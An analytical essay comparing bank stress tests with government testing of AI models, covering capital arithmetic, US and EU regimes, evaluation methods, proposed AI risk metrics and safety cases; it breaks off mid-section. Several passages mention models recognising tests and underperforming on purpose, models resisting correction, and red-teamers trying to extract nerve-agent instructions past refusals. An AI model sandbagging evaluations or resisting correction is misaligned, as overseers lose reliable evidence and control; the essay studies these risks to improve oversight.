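# Lessons of bank stress testing for government evaluations of AI systems

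## How bank stress tests and government AI evaluations work

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in an imagined crisis and whether it would have enough left. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, have run such tests on large banks since 2009. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that train the models, run most evaluations themselves, but since 2023 the American and British governments and the European Union have each set up a body whose tasks include testing.

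In both bank stress tests and government AI evaluations, an official has to judge, before anything goes wrong, how a private firm's balance sheet or product would hold up, even though the firm knows far more about it. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for about seventeen years, and have changed their minds about who should compute the results, how much the banks may see beforehand and what consequences a poor result should have. Governments that test AI models now face the same choices, with much less law behind them and a much younger science of measurement.

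### Bank capital

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with money it owes to others, mainly depositors and bondholders, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. For example, a bank with $100 billion of loans might have $92 billion of deposits and other debts and $8 billion of capital. If borrowers default and the loans lose $5 billion in value, the owners bear the whole loss and everyone else can still get their money back. If the loans lose $10 billion, the bank owes more than it owns and has failed.

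In practice the trouble starts well before that point. Depositors and lenders cannot see how sound a bank's loans are, so they withdraw their money as soon as they suspect that its capital is running out. To repay them all at once, the bank must sell assets at whatever price it can get, which adds to its losses. Even a bank that survives may stop lending to protect its remaining capital, and this spreads the problem to households and firms. Barr (2025), who was at the US Treasury in 2009 and later became the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, describes such a loss of confidence in the autumn of 2008 in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Large banks could not credibly say how exposed they were to bad mortgages, so investors assumed the worst and drove their share prices down, which made it harder for the banks to raise new capital.

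Supervisors require each bank to keep its capital ratio above a minimum. The ratio is the bank's highest-quality equity (common equity tier 1, or CET1) divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Barr reports that the ratio at large US banks has risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis, and gives the stress tests part of the credit.

However, the ratio can understate losses from plausible events that are missing from the historical data behind it. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, gives the example of a home mortgage. Regulators set the risk weight of a mortgage from losses over some past period. That period may not include a large nationwide fall in house prices, even though one is plausible, and the weight will then understate the losses such a fall would cause. A stress test estimates those losses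 directly.

### From scenario to response

*Stress Testing Governance* (2022) traces stress testing to the sixteenth century, long before banks adopted it, when engineers wanted to know whether a structure might break in a storm, an earthquake or a flood. Nobody can push a working bank until it fails, as an engineer can load a beam until it snaps, so a bank stress test is a calculation about the bank, done in a fixed order of steps.

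A bank stress test begins with an imagined crisis, or scenario, in which the supervisor sets paths for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The US scenario runs for nine quarters. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, has published a recommendation of three years in quarterly steps, long enough for different kinds of loss and income to show up. The usual standard is "severe but plausible". As part of that standard, the Federal Reserve requires unemployment in its severe scenario to peak at 10% or higher, however healthy the economy is at the time. Barr explains that borrowers look safest in good times, so a scenario that only worsened the current forecast would be too mild just when banks were taking the most risk.

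Next, the bank hands over data on its loans, securities and trading positions. Economic models then estimate the bank's losses and income under the scenario. One model might estimate how many more credit-card holders stop paying when unemployment rises by a percentage point, and another how far fee income drops when markets fall. Income matters because a bank keeps earning during a recession, and those earnings absorb part of the losses.

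In a supervisor-run test, the authority uses its own models to compute the results from data the firm supplies. In a firm-run test, the firm computes its own results, usually under rules set by the authority, which then checks the results. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, treats the supervisor-run kind as the typical regulatory test and adds that banks also run tests with their own risk-management tools. From those tests, the supervisor learns how good the bank's risk management is.

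Subtracting each quarter's losses from the bank's capital and adding its income gives a path for the capital ratio. The lowest point on that path is what counts, because the bank has to get through its worst quarter even if it recovers later. A bank that starts at 12%, drops to 7% in the sixth quarter and climbs back to 9% by the end is judged on the 7%.

Finally, if a bank's capital falls too low in the test, the supervisor usually makes the bank build up more. According to Judge, the common method is to forgo dividends and share buybacks so that profits stay inside the bank. The United States has gone further since 2020: the size of the projected fall helps determine each large bank's stress capital buffer, extra capital it must hold, with a floor of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* says that a poor performance "directly results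 in higher total mandatory capital levels", and a strong one lowers them.

### The main testing regimes

Banks were using stress tests on their own trading portfolios before 2008, and the International Monetary Fund had adopted a form of them for its reviews of member countries after the emerging-market crises of the late 1990s. Neither kind of test determined how much capital a bank had to hold. Tarullo, who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, says stress tests were first used for that purpose in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which US authorities ran on 19 of the largest banking groups in early 2009. He describes it as fairly rudimentary. Each bank ran its own model on the Federal Reserve's scenario, and supervisors then reviewed the results, compared them with independent benchmarks and made their own loss estimates. The authorities then ordered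 ten of the banks to raise capital. Feldberg (2024), a Federal Reserve analyst at the time of the SCAP, told a congressional hearing that the test was "a revelation and a revolution" in supervision, because until then supervisors had mostly examined a bank's condition at a single point in time.

The Federal Reserve said in 2009 that the SCAP buffer was not a new capital standard, but Congress made stress testing permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis. The act requires both the Federal Reserve and the large banks themselves to run tests. The Federal Reserve must evaluate whether banks have the capital to absorb losses and publish a summary, but, as Tarullo points out, the act does not specify what should happen to a bank that falls short. The Federal Reserve filled that gap with the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), a yearly review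 of what banks planned to pay their shareholders, first run in 2011. CCAR soon used the results of the Dodd-Frank test, which by then came mostly from the Federal Reserve's own models. The Federal Reserve would object to a bank's plan by default if the bank fell below a capital minimum in any quarter of the scenario, and it could also object if it found the bank's planning poor. In 2020 the stress capital buffer became the main consequence of the test, and the Federal Reserve stopped objecting to plans on the grounds of poor planning.

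Europe also began stress testing banks in 2009. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the tests that year and in 2010, and its successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), has run the EU-wide tests since 2011. The European Central Bank (ECB) joined in 2014, when it examined the largest eurozone banks before taking over their supervision. The adverse scenario in the EBA's 2025 test would have wiped out €229 billion of capital at 64 banks, according to a headline in the trade publication Risk.net.

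The Bank of England first tested all the major UK banks together in 2014. FF News reported that the Bank's 2025 test used both its own estimates and the banks' estimates, that it gave results for each bank by name, and that the results help set capital buffers. Tarullo lists China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland among the other places that use stress tests, and warns that the tests vary considerably between jurisdictions, partly because the authorities have different legal powers. "Bank stress testing" therefore covers several different regimes, and much of what follows about the American test would be wrong about the European one.

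### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation also starts with a feared outcome and, at least in principle, ends in a decision. The evaluator picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen, and gives the model tasks that require it. The evaluator then compares the model's score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government requires stronger safeguards.

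The steps in between are quite unlike a stress test. A bank supervisor works from a bank's records, while an AI evaluator tests the model itself and can observe the behaviour in question directly instead of inferring it from a spreadsheet. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bank supervisors have never had this problem with loan books. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites research in which frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, could choose to underperform on evaluations they recognised. A model can also score low because the evaluator wrote poor instructions or gave it too little time. The effort to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

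Most evaluations take one of four forms. The simplest is a question set. A model might answer several hundred multiple-choice questions on how to rescue a failed virology experiment, and software compares its score with those of working virologists. This takes minutes, and anyone with the questions can repeat it. But a model that answers correctly may still be unable to do the work. Scores also mean little once the questions are in a model's training data, so evaluators keep some tests hidden from developers, or "held out".

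An agent task comes closer to the work itself. The evaluator gives the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server and retrieving a hidden file. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the file or does not. However, a practice server is usually tidier and less well defended than a real company's network.

In red-teaming, people attack the model's safeguards. A group of chemists might spend two weeks trying to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent despite its refusals. Their findings depend on their skill, their time and how much access the developer gives them. Mehta proposes to weight red-team hours by access. An hour with the model's full internals counts as 1.0, an hour with permission to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. Mehta calls these numbers placeholders. The concern behind them is justified, because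 outside evaluators, including national institutes, often get less access than the developer's own staff.

The fourth form, a human-uplift trial, measures how people perform with and without the model. Researchers might randomly assign volunteers with no laboratory training to use either the model or only an internet search, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Of the four forms, this comes closest to showing whether the model makes an attack easier for somebody, which is what a government wants to know. But it is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released a newer model before the results are in.

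None of these yields anything like a capital ratio. A bank's capital is an accounting quantity that an auditor can check against the books. Mehta writes that for an AI model's capability there is "no accounting identity to audit". Two competent teams can test the same model for the same ability and get different results, with no equivalent of the books to check them against.

### Who evaluates AI models now

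Developers do most AI evaluation themselves. The largest have published policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that tie safeguards to the results of their own tests. Some also let outside evaluators, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, test their systems on terms the developer agrees to. In banking terms, nearly all of this is firm-run testing, and in most places no authority has set the rules for it.

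The US government's main tester of AI systems is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It began as a safety institute, but according to Mehta, the government shifted its focus to standards and innovation in 2025 and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, calls this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light-touch regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026).

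A developer can decline to sign one of these agreements, whereas a large US bank must take its stress test. On the day of the announcement, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory, and that it could get a voluntary version using the existing tools of CAISI and of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A month later, the White House took a voluntary route with Executive Order 14409. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks*. The order also directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, so part of the testing will take place out of public view, within the national security agencies.

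The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests frontier models and depends on developers' cooperation. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees these duties. No major Western jurisdiction yet has a compulsory AI test whose results the authority calculates itself, as US bank supervisors have done since Dodd-Frank, because European firms run their own required tests and firms can refuse the tests run by the American and British governments.

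Central banks have enough technical staff to check a firm's claims for themselves, and Mehta sees the beginnings of this capacity in all three bodies. It is less clear to what extent standards exist for judging those claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that the proposal described obligations, and especially the overriding of state law, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

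### Earlier comparisons of the two

The fullest attempt to apply bank stress testing to AI came from Microsoft. In December 2024, its Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields, including civil aviation and pharmaceuticals, and commissioned a case study of testing in each. Kathryn Judge of Columbia Law School wrote the one on banks, which was published in 2025. Judge considers regulatory stress testing one of the most important innovations to come out of the 2008 crisis, but holds that its benefits depend on the conditions in which a supervisor runs it. Supervisors could be rigorous in 2009 because Congress had already approved $700 billion, some of which could go to any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise private money. Without a remedy like that, Judge argues, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news. This is a concern for AI evaluations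 because a government that finds a dangerous capability has no equivalent fund to draw on.

Microsoft drew a softer conclusion from the same material in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which sorts six of the eight fields into two groups and treats genome editing and nanoscience separately. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict tests before a product may enter use, which offer strong assurance but adapt slowly. Bank stress testing and cybersecurity have adaptive regimes, where a test may serve more to produce insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. That description fits some stress tests well but not the main American one, which regulators have been able to use to stop dividends since 2011 and which has fed directly into capital requirements since 2020. Microsoft also develops models that CAISI tests, so it has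 a stake in which interpretation is accepted. In the paper, experts from all eight fields also agreed that early design choices matter a great deal because they are hard to scale down or undo later, a finding that fits less well with a developer's interests.

Mehta borrows more widely from bank regulation, matching six parts of the post-crisis rulebook, such as capital buffers and "living wills" for failing banks, to possible AI counterparts. Stress testing is not one of the six. Mehta classes it as a tool for strengthening individual institutions, and thinks AI governance already has something comparable in dangerous-capability evaluations. In Mehta's view, AI governance lacks a way to see risk build up across several developers at once. The proposal is untested, and Mehta acknowledges limits to the analogy. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. No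 market continuously reprices a developer's risk as investors reprice a bank's. And no central bank can step in with money after a dangerous system spreads. Mehta also notes that ratios and buffers could make AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and answers that pilot exercises are meant to test and correct the metrics.

Some of the people closest to policy prefer approaches other than bank stress testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a watchdog like FINRA, which US brokerage firms fund and which regulates them under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a board of independent experts that would review AI models, with industry funding for staff and computing. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation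 Administration. Both plans mainly address who should do the testing and with what authority, and leave the design of the tests open. Bank stress testing offers more guidance on design, because supervisors have had to write scenarios, build models and defend the results year after year.

The reverse stress test may suit AI better than the standard stress test. The analyst starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends this method when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, and argues that this is generally true of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. Bank supervisors can at least start with a recession, since recessions have happened before, but evaluators of a new model often have to decide first what failure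 would look like.

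## Deciding what the test measures

A bank stress test can produce a single number, the lowest capital ratio, because supervisors settled long ago that a bank fails when it runs short of capital. AI evaluations produce scores on unrelated tasks, and there is no accepted way to combine them into one measure of how dangerous the model is. Without such a measure, a test designer has trouble saying what counts as a pass, which affects nearly everything else in a test regime.

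### The sum behind a bank's result

A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses $30 billion on loan defaults and $8 billion on its trading positions. It earns $20 billion before those losses.

| | $ billion | % of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 60 | 12.0 |
| Income before losses | +20 | +4.0 |
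| Loan losses | −30 | −6.0 |
| Trading losses | −8 | −1.6 |
| Capital at the low point | 42 | 8.4 |

The ratio falls by 3.6 percentage points. In the United States, such a fall is the main component of a bank's stress capital buffer.

The example leaves out taxes and asset growth, and it treats nine quarters as a single step. The real calculation is more detailed, especially about timing. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Framework and Model Methodology*, a quarter's charge for loan losses generally equals that quarter's losses plus whatever the bank must add to its reserves to cover expected losses over the next four quarters, so capital falls before many of the borrowers have defaulted. But every item is still a dollar amount that adds to capital or subtracts from it.

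Supervisors can do this sum because five conditions hold. The losses share a unit, and they can be added together. Supervisors have decades of data on how loans behave. Everyone agrees on the point at which a bank has failed, and the remedy for a shortfall is measured in the same unit as the shortfall.

### The same conditions in AI testing

Evaluations of frontier models focus mainly on three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction.

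The harms from cyberattacks come closest to sharing a common unit, because stolen money, ransoms and lost business all have a price. Economists can put a price on deaths in an epidemic too, but few people would let an evaluator trade deaths against ransomed companies. A model that evades its monitoring may not have caused any harm yet. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee consider the narrower case of AI agents working inside companies. Even there, they see no defensible rate for converting a leaked customer record into dollars or into a breach of compliance rules. They write that fixing a rate anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

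Bank losses add up because the scenario holds the rest of the world fixed. Once the supervisor has decreed 10% unemployment, mortgage losses and credit-card losses are just two amounts of money. Harm from an AI agent builds up along a chain in which each link multiplies the others. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the standard formula for expected credit losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the size of the loan and by the share of it that the bank would lose. Their version is:

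expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius means how many records, accounts or systems the action can reach. The probability of a harmful action depends on how long the agent works before anyone reviews it. If the chance of a harmful action is h at each step, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is one in a thousand, that is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Even an evaluator who measures h perfectly can't judge the agent's risk without knowing how its owner will use it.

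The three factors also tend to rise together. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes a harmful action more likely, hides it from the people who might undo it, and widens its reach. In a simulation with made-up parameters, Nagaraj and Lee found that expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages.

Even banks have less data than the phrase "decades of loss data" suggests. Covas (2024), in *Testimony of Francisco Covas*, points out that the Federal Reserve's own policy on scenarios lists only four severe American recessions since the Second World War. Covas is head of research at the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. AI evaluators have even less to work with. The record of cyberattacks is long, but it comes mostly from before AI could do much to help attackers. There is no series of AI-assisted epidemics or serious losses of control to fit a model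 to. Unlike recessions, attackers also study the defences and change their methods.

Officials can, however, set the failure point themselves. In 2009 the existing rules required banks to meet a 4% capital ratio using a broad class of capital that included some preferred shares. Tarullo recounts that for the SCAP, the authorities for the first time required banks to meet a 4% ratio with common equity alone. In the following months the banks raised even more capital than the test results required. A government could set thresholds for AI models too, though it would have less experience to base them on.

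The remedy for failing a bank stress test is harder to copy for AI. Suppose the invented bank had lost $38 billion on trading instead of $8 billion. Its capital would have fallen to $12 billion, or 2.4%, which is $8 billion short of the 4% line used in 2009, and it could repair the damage by selling $8 billion of new shares. Now suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the limit is 40%. The developer can add filters, restrict who may use the model or hold back the release, but nobody can tell from the score how much of each would be enough. Nagaraj and Lee add that safeguards, unlike dollars, are not interchangeable, so a company with plenty of human reviewers cannot use them to make a payment reversible. Some harm, such as the theft of a dataset, cannot be repaired afterwards.

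One part of the bank test already deals with harm of this sort. Operational risk covers losses from fraud, cyberattacks, natural disasters and legal failures, which are often rare, sometimes enormous and in some cases deliberate. Nagaraj and Lee think methods from this field suit AI incidents better than credit models do. According to Covas, the 2023 stress test put operational losses at $185 billion, about a quarter of all projected losses, yet the Federal Reserve had no standard for the size or type of event it assumed and did not tell banks their individual figures. Covas, who represents banks that would like the total to be smaller, calls it arbitrary. The complaint is still a reasonable warning for AI, because the total was hard to defend even though operational losses are all measured in dollars and can be added together.

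### From a test score to a laboratory bench

The best evidence on the gap between test scores and real-world harm comes from biology. Frontier models outperform experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the models help beginners do the work by hand.

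The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

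The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they later calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures from the trial look less reassuring. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about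 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A government would have recorded no effect from this trial if it counted finished sequences, and a modest effect if it counted steps. Someone has to choose between those measures, preferably before seeing the data. Even in this carefully registered trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task fivefold after the participants had finished, though before learning who was in which group.

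The models' help often did not carry over to the lab work. In the cloning task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Part of the gap may therefore reflect weak elicitation, and more practised users might have got more out of the same systems.

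To convert a benchmark score into expected deaths, an evaluator would need to quantify three links: from the score to success in the laboratory, from that success to a working weapon, and from the weapon to an attack. Studying the first link took an eight-week trial with 153 people, and the estimate ranges from a quarter less success to 2.6 times as much. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. It used models that developers have since replaced, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A bank supervisor is also uncertain how unemployment affects defaults and how defaults affect losses, but can estimate both effects from records that banks already keep.

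### Mehta's three metrics

The nearest thing to a capital ratio for AI is in Mehta's proposal, which covers models that developers use inside their own companies. It has three metrics. "Effective compute-at-risk" stands for how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the most autonomous or the most widely deployed system in the industry. "Cumulative red-team hours" counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model:

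CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

The third metric, an "alignment robustness score" between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure.

Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.15, its compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10^25. However, the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X is in it. Models in that tier need 1,000 weighted red-team hours, and Model X falls well short:

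| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the agent's network, stop the agent from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and give independent evaluators access.

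This approach is attractive because a developer that hides information gets a worse score, and one that gives outside testers poor access earns less credit for the hours those testers work. Mehta also acknowledges that the access weights and every threshold in the example are placeholders until a pilot can calibrate them.

Some problems would remain after calibration, though. Mehta attributes Model X's place in the top tier to partial disclosure and singles out the wide range for autonomy, but the uncertainty about reach decides the tier. Even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score with reach at 0.25 would be 5.25 × 10^25, still above the threshold. The red-team floor has a similar problem. Model X needs 412 more weighted hours, which the developer's own staff could supply by working about 1,370 more hours, unless the regulator discounted repeated probing, as Mehta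 suggests. An hour of testing by the national institute counts as 0.4, hardly more than the 0.3 for an in-house hour, because the institute has such limited access.

Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's current leaders. This doesn't matter when ranking developers against each other on a single date, but it does matter to a regulator who follows one model over time. If a rival builds a far more autonomous agent, Model X's autonomy score and compute-at-risk both drop, even though Model X hasn't changed. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, which makes sense for identifying the most exposed developer but not for judging whether a given model is safe.

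More importantly, none of the three metrics measures whether Model X can help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power station. Training compute is only a rough stand-in for ability. Mehta handles dangerous capabilities separately, with a trigger that tightens controls as soon as a model crosses a declared threshold in an evaluation. The proposal also keeps the three metrics separate, each with its own unit and threshold, so even the closest imitation of a capital ratio does not produce a single number.

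### How accurate the bank's number is

Mehta argues in defence that risk-weighted assets are also estimates, yet supervisors have found them useful. The argument is even stronger for stress tests, because the invented bank's starting capital of $60 billion is an accounting figure, but a model produces the $42 billion at the low point. The model estimates a fall of 3.6 points, but the true fall is 5.6 points if the model is 20% too optimistic about both loan losses and income, and 1.6 points if it is 20% too pessimistic about both.

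For years the Federal Reserve could not say how large such errors were. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that the Fed had not analysed how its modelling decisions affected the overall results, although its own guidance on models calls for this. GAO reported that, as of March 2020, the Fed still had no process for communicating the uncertainty around its estimates of capital after stress.

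Covas gives examples of what can go wrong. In the Federal Reserve's models, a bank's running costs rose in proportion to its total assets. When banks' deposits at the central bank swelled during the pandemic, the models projected higher expenses, even though such deposits cost almost nothing to manage. One domestic bank's stress capital buffer fell from 5.6% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2021, then rose to 4.8% by 2023. For the invented bank, that rise would require another $11.5 billion in capital. Some of the movement is legitimate because scenarios and portfolios change every year, but the Federal Reserve (2025) itself later proposed making its revenue projections less sensitive to a firm's recent performance.

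The evidence against the loan-loss models is weaker. Covas shows that they project higher losses than the banks' own models do for every type of loan except credit cards. That could mean the Federal Reserve's models overestimate losses or that the banks' models underestimate them, and only a severe recession would show which.

The pandemic provided a partial check on the test's estimate of trading losses. The 2020 test used a market shock that happened to resemble the real one of March 2020, as two banking advocates noted in *The Fed’s stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Results under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projected trading and counterparty losses of $83 billion, but trading turned out to be a source of strength for the banks, according to *COVID-19 as a stress test* (2022). The two results are not directly comparable,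 because actual trading revenue includes fees and the margins banks earn on clients' trades, while the test assumes that months of market losses arrive at once and that banks cannot hedge. Government money also propped up the whole economy and spared banks huge losses, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*.

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest tests, starting in 2028. If results vary randomly around a fixed level, averaging halves the typical change from one year to the next but does not make either year's estimate more accurate. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) similarly argues that averaging reduces volatility but not fragility.

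So we should trust the bank number less than its decimal point suggests, and requiring AI metrics to be precise before anyone uses them would have ruled out the stress test too. But errors in an AI metric are harder to prove. Covas could find the mistake about running costs because banks publish those costs, and people can argue over the $83 billion because trading desks had actual results in dollars. No later accounts will show what Model X's compute-at-risk should have been, so a bad AI metric could stay in use for years without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

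### Thresholds and safety cases

A threshold judgement requires less than a single number does, because each capability threshold applies to one domain and evaluators don't have to weigh epidemics against cyberattacks. It also makes better use of imprecise evidence. Hong and colleagues could not have estimated expected deaths, but suppose the threshold had been a tripling of a beginner's chance of success at a typical task. The top of their range was 2.62, so an evaluator could have said that the models of mid-2025, when used by lightly trained beginners, were probably below the threshold.

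Choosing the threshold is difficult. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful. A yes-or-no verdict also hides the margin. With a 4% minimum, a bank that ends the scenario at 4.1% and one that ends at 8.4% both pass, but a supervisor would want to know which is which. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by publishing the estimate and its range next to the verdict.

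A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce them. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot give useful help with a pathogen, and cite evaluation results as evidence. If the model can give such help, the developer would have to argue that filters and checks on users will stop the wrong people from getting it, and the evaluator would try to disprove that claim instead. This format suits AI because much of the danger depends on the setting. Model X is riskier than a sealed-off agent partly because it can write to a software pipeline, and a safety case can address that connection directly.

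Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They replace the capital figure with the set of all combinations of safeguards under which a deployment would be acceptable. A payments agent might be acceptable only if a person approves every transfer or transfers are small and reversible. The set can also be empty. They prove that if an agent can take an irreversible action that reviewers cannot intercept, no amount of detection or rollback will satisfy a strict enough limit on catastrophic harm, so the company has to remove that ability. A capital ratio could not show this, because the remedy for a low ratio is always more capital.

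A regulator can combine thresholds and safety cases by requiring a full safety case for any domain in which a model scores high. This would put the most demanding work where the evidence of danger is strongest. But a safety case can be persuasive and wrong, particularly when the developer writes it and the real danger is one that nobody thought to list. Safety cases are also hard to compare. The Federal Reserve can rank more than 30 large banks by their capital after stress and see at once which are weakest, whereas a regulator with 30 safety cases would have to read them all and might still not know which model to worry about first.

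## Choosing who designs, runs and scores the test

A developer that writes a safety case chooses which dangers to discuss, gathers the evidence and argues for the verdict. A government could give those jobs to three different parties. Designing a test means choosing the feared outcome, writing the scenario or tasks, and setting the pass mark. Running it means producing the results, such as a bank's projected losses or a model's attempts at a hacking task. Scoring it means deciding how far to trust the results and whether they meet the pass mark. Schools often split the work this way. An exam board writes the exam, teachers supervise it, and markers who have never met the pupils grade the answers.

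American and European bank supervisors have divided the work of designing, running and scoring stress tests quite differently, and the best evidence on what happens when firms run their own tests comes from Europe.

### Who does what in the two big bank tests

Large American banks run their own stress tests, but in the test that determines capital, the Federal Reserve writes the scenario, projects the losses with its own models and sets each bank's buffer. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the rules cover banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets. The models apply the same parameters to every bank, so two banks whose loans look identical in the data get the same projected loss rates, even if one is much better at collecting from struggling borrowers.

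The EU-wide test involves many more institutions. In the 2018 round, the European Systemic Risk Board, a body of central banks and supervisors that monitors risks to the whole financial system, approved the adverse scenario. The EBA wrote a common method. Each bank then calculated its own losses, usually with its own models, and filled in templates with up to 900,000 data points. The bank's supervisor checked the figures (the ECB for large eurozone banks, a national authority for banks outside the euro), and the EBA ran automated checks and published the results. The method limits what a bank can assume. For example, it caps the interest a bank may expect from bad loans and holds the balance sheet constant for three years, so a bank cannot assume that it would sell assets to limit its losses.

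*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019) describes how the ECB checks banks' projections in three cycles over several months. After the first cycle, each bank receives a list of where its projections differ materially from those of the ECB's own models and of similar banks. It must then "comply or explain". If a gap remains in the last cycle and the ECB finds the explanation too weak, the bank must adopt the ECB's view.

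### What banks did with their own models

In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) looked for signs that banks had adjusted their models to suit the test. They compared 50 banks in the 2014 and 2016 rounds. They could not see the banks' models, but the EBA had published each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan and year. From these they estimated how each bank's losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation, which gave them a rough copy of its model for each round. They then ran the 2014 copies on the 2016 test and vice versa.

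| Projected credit losses, € billion | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | 254 | 237 |
| 2016 models | 387 | 179 |

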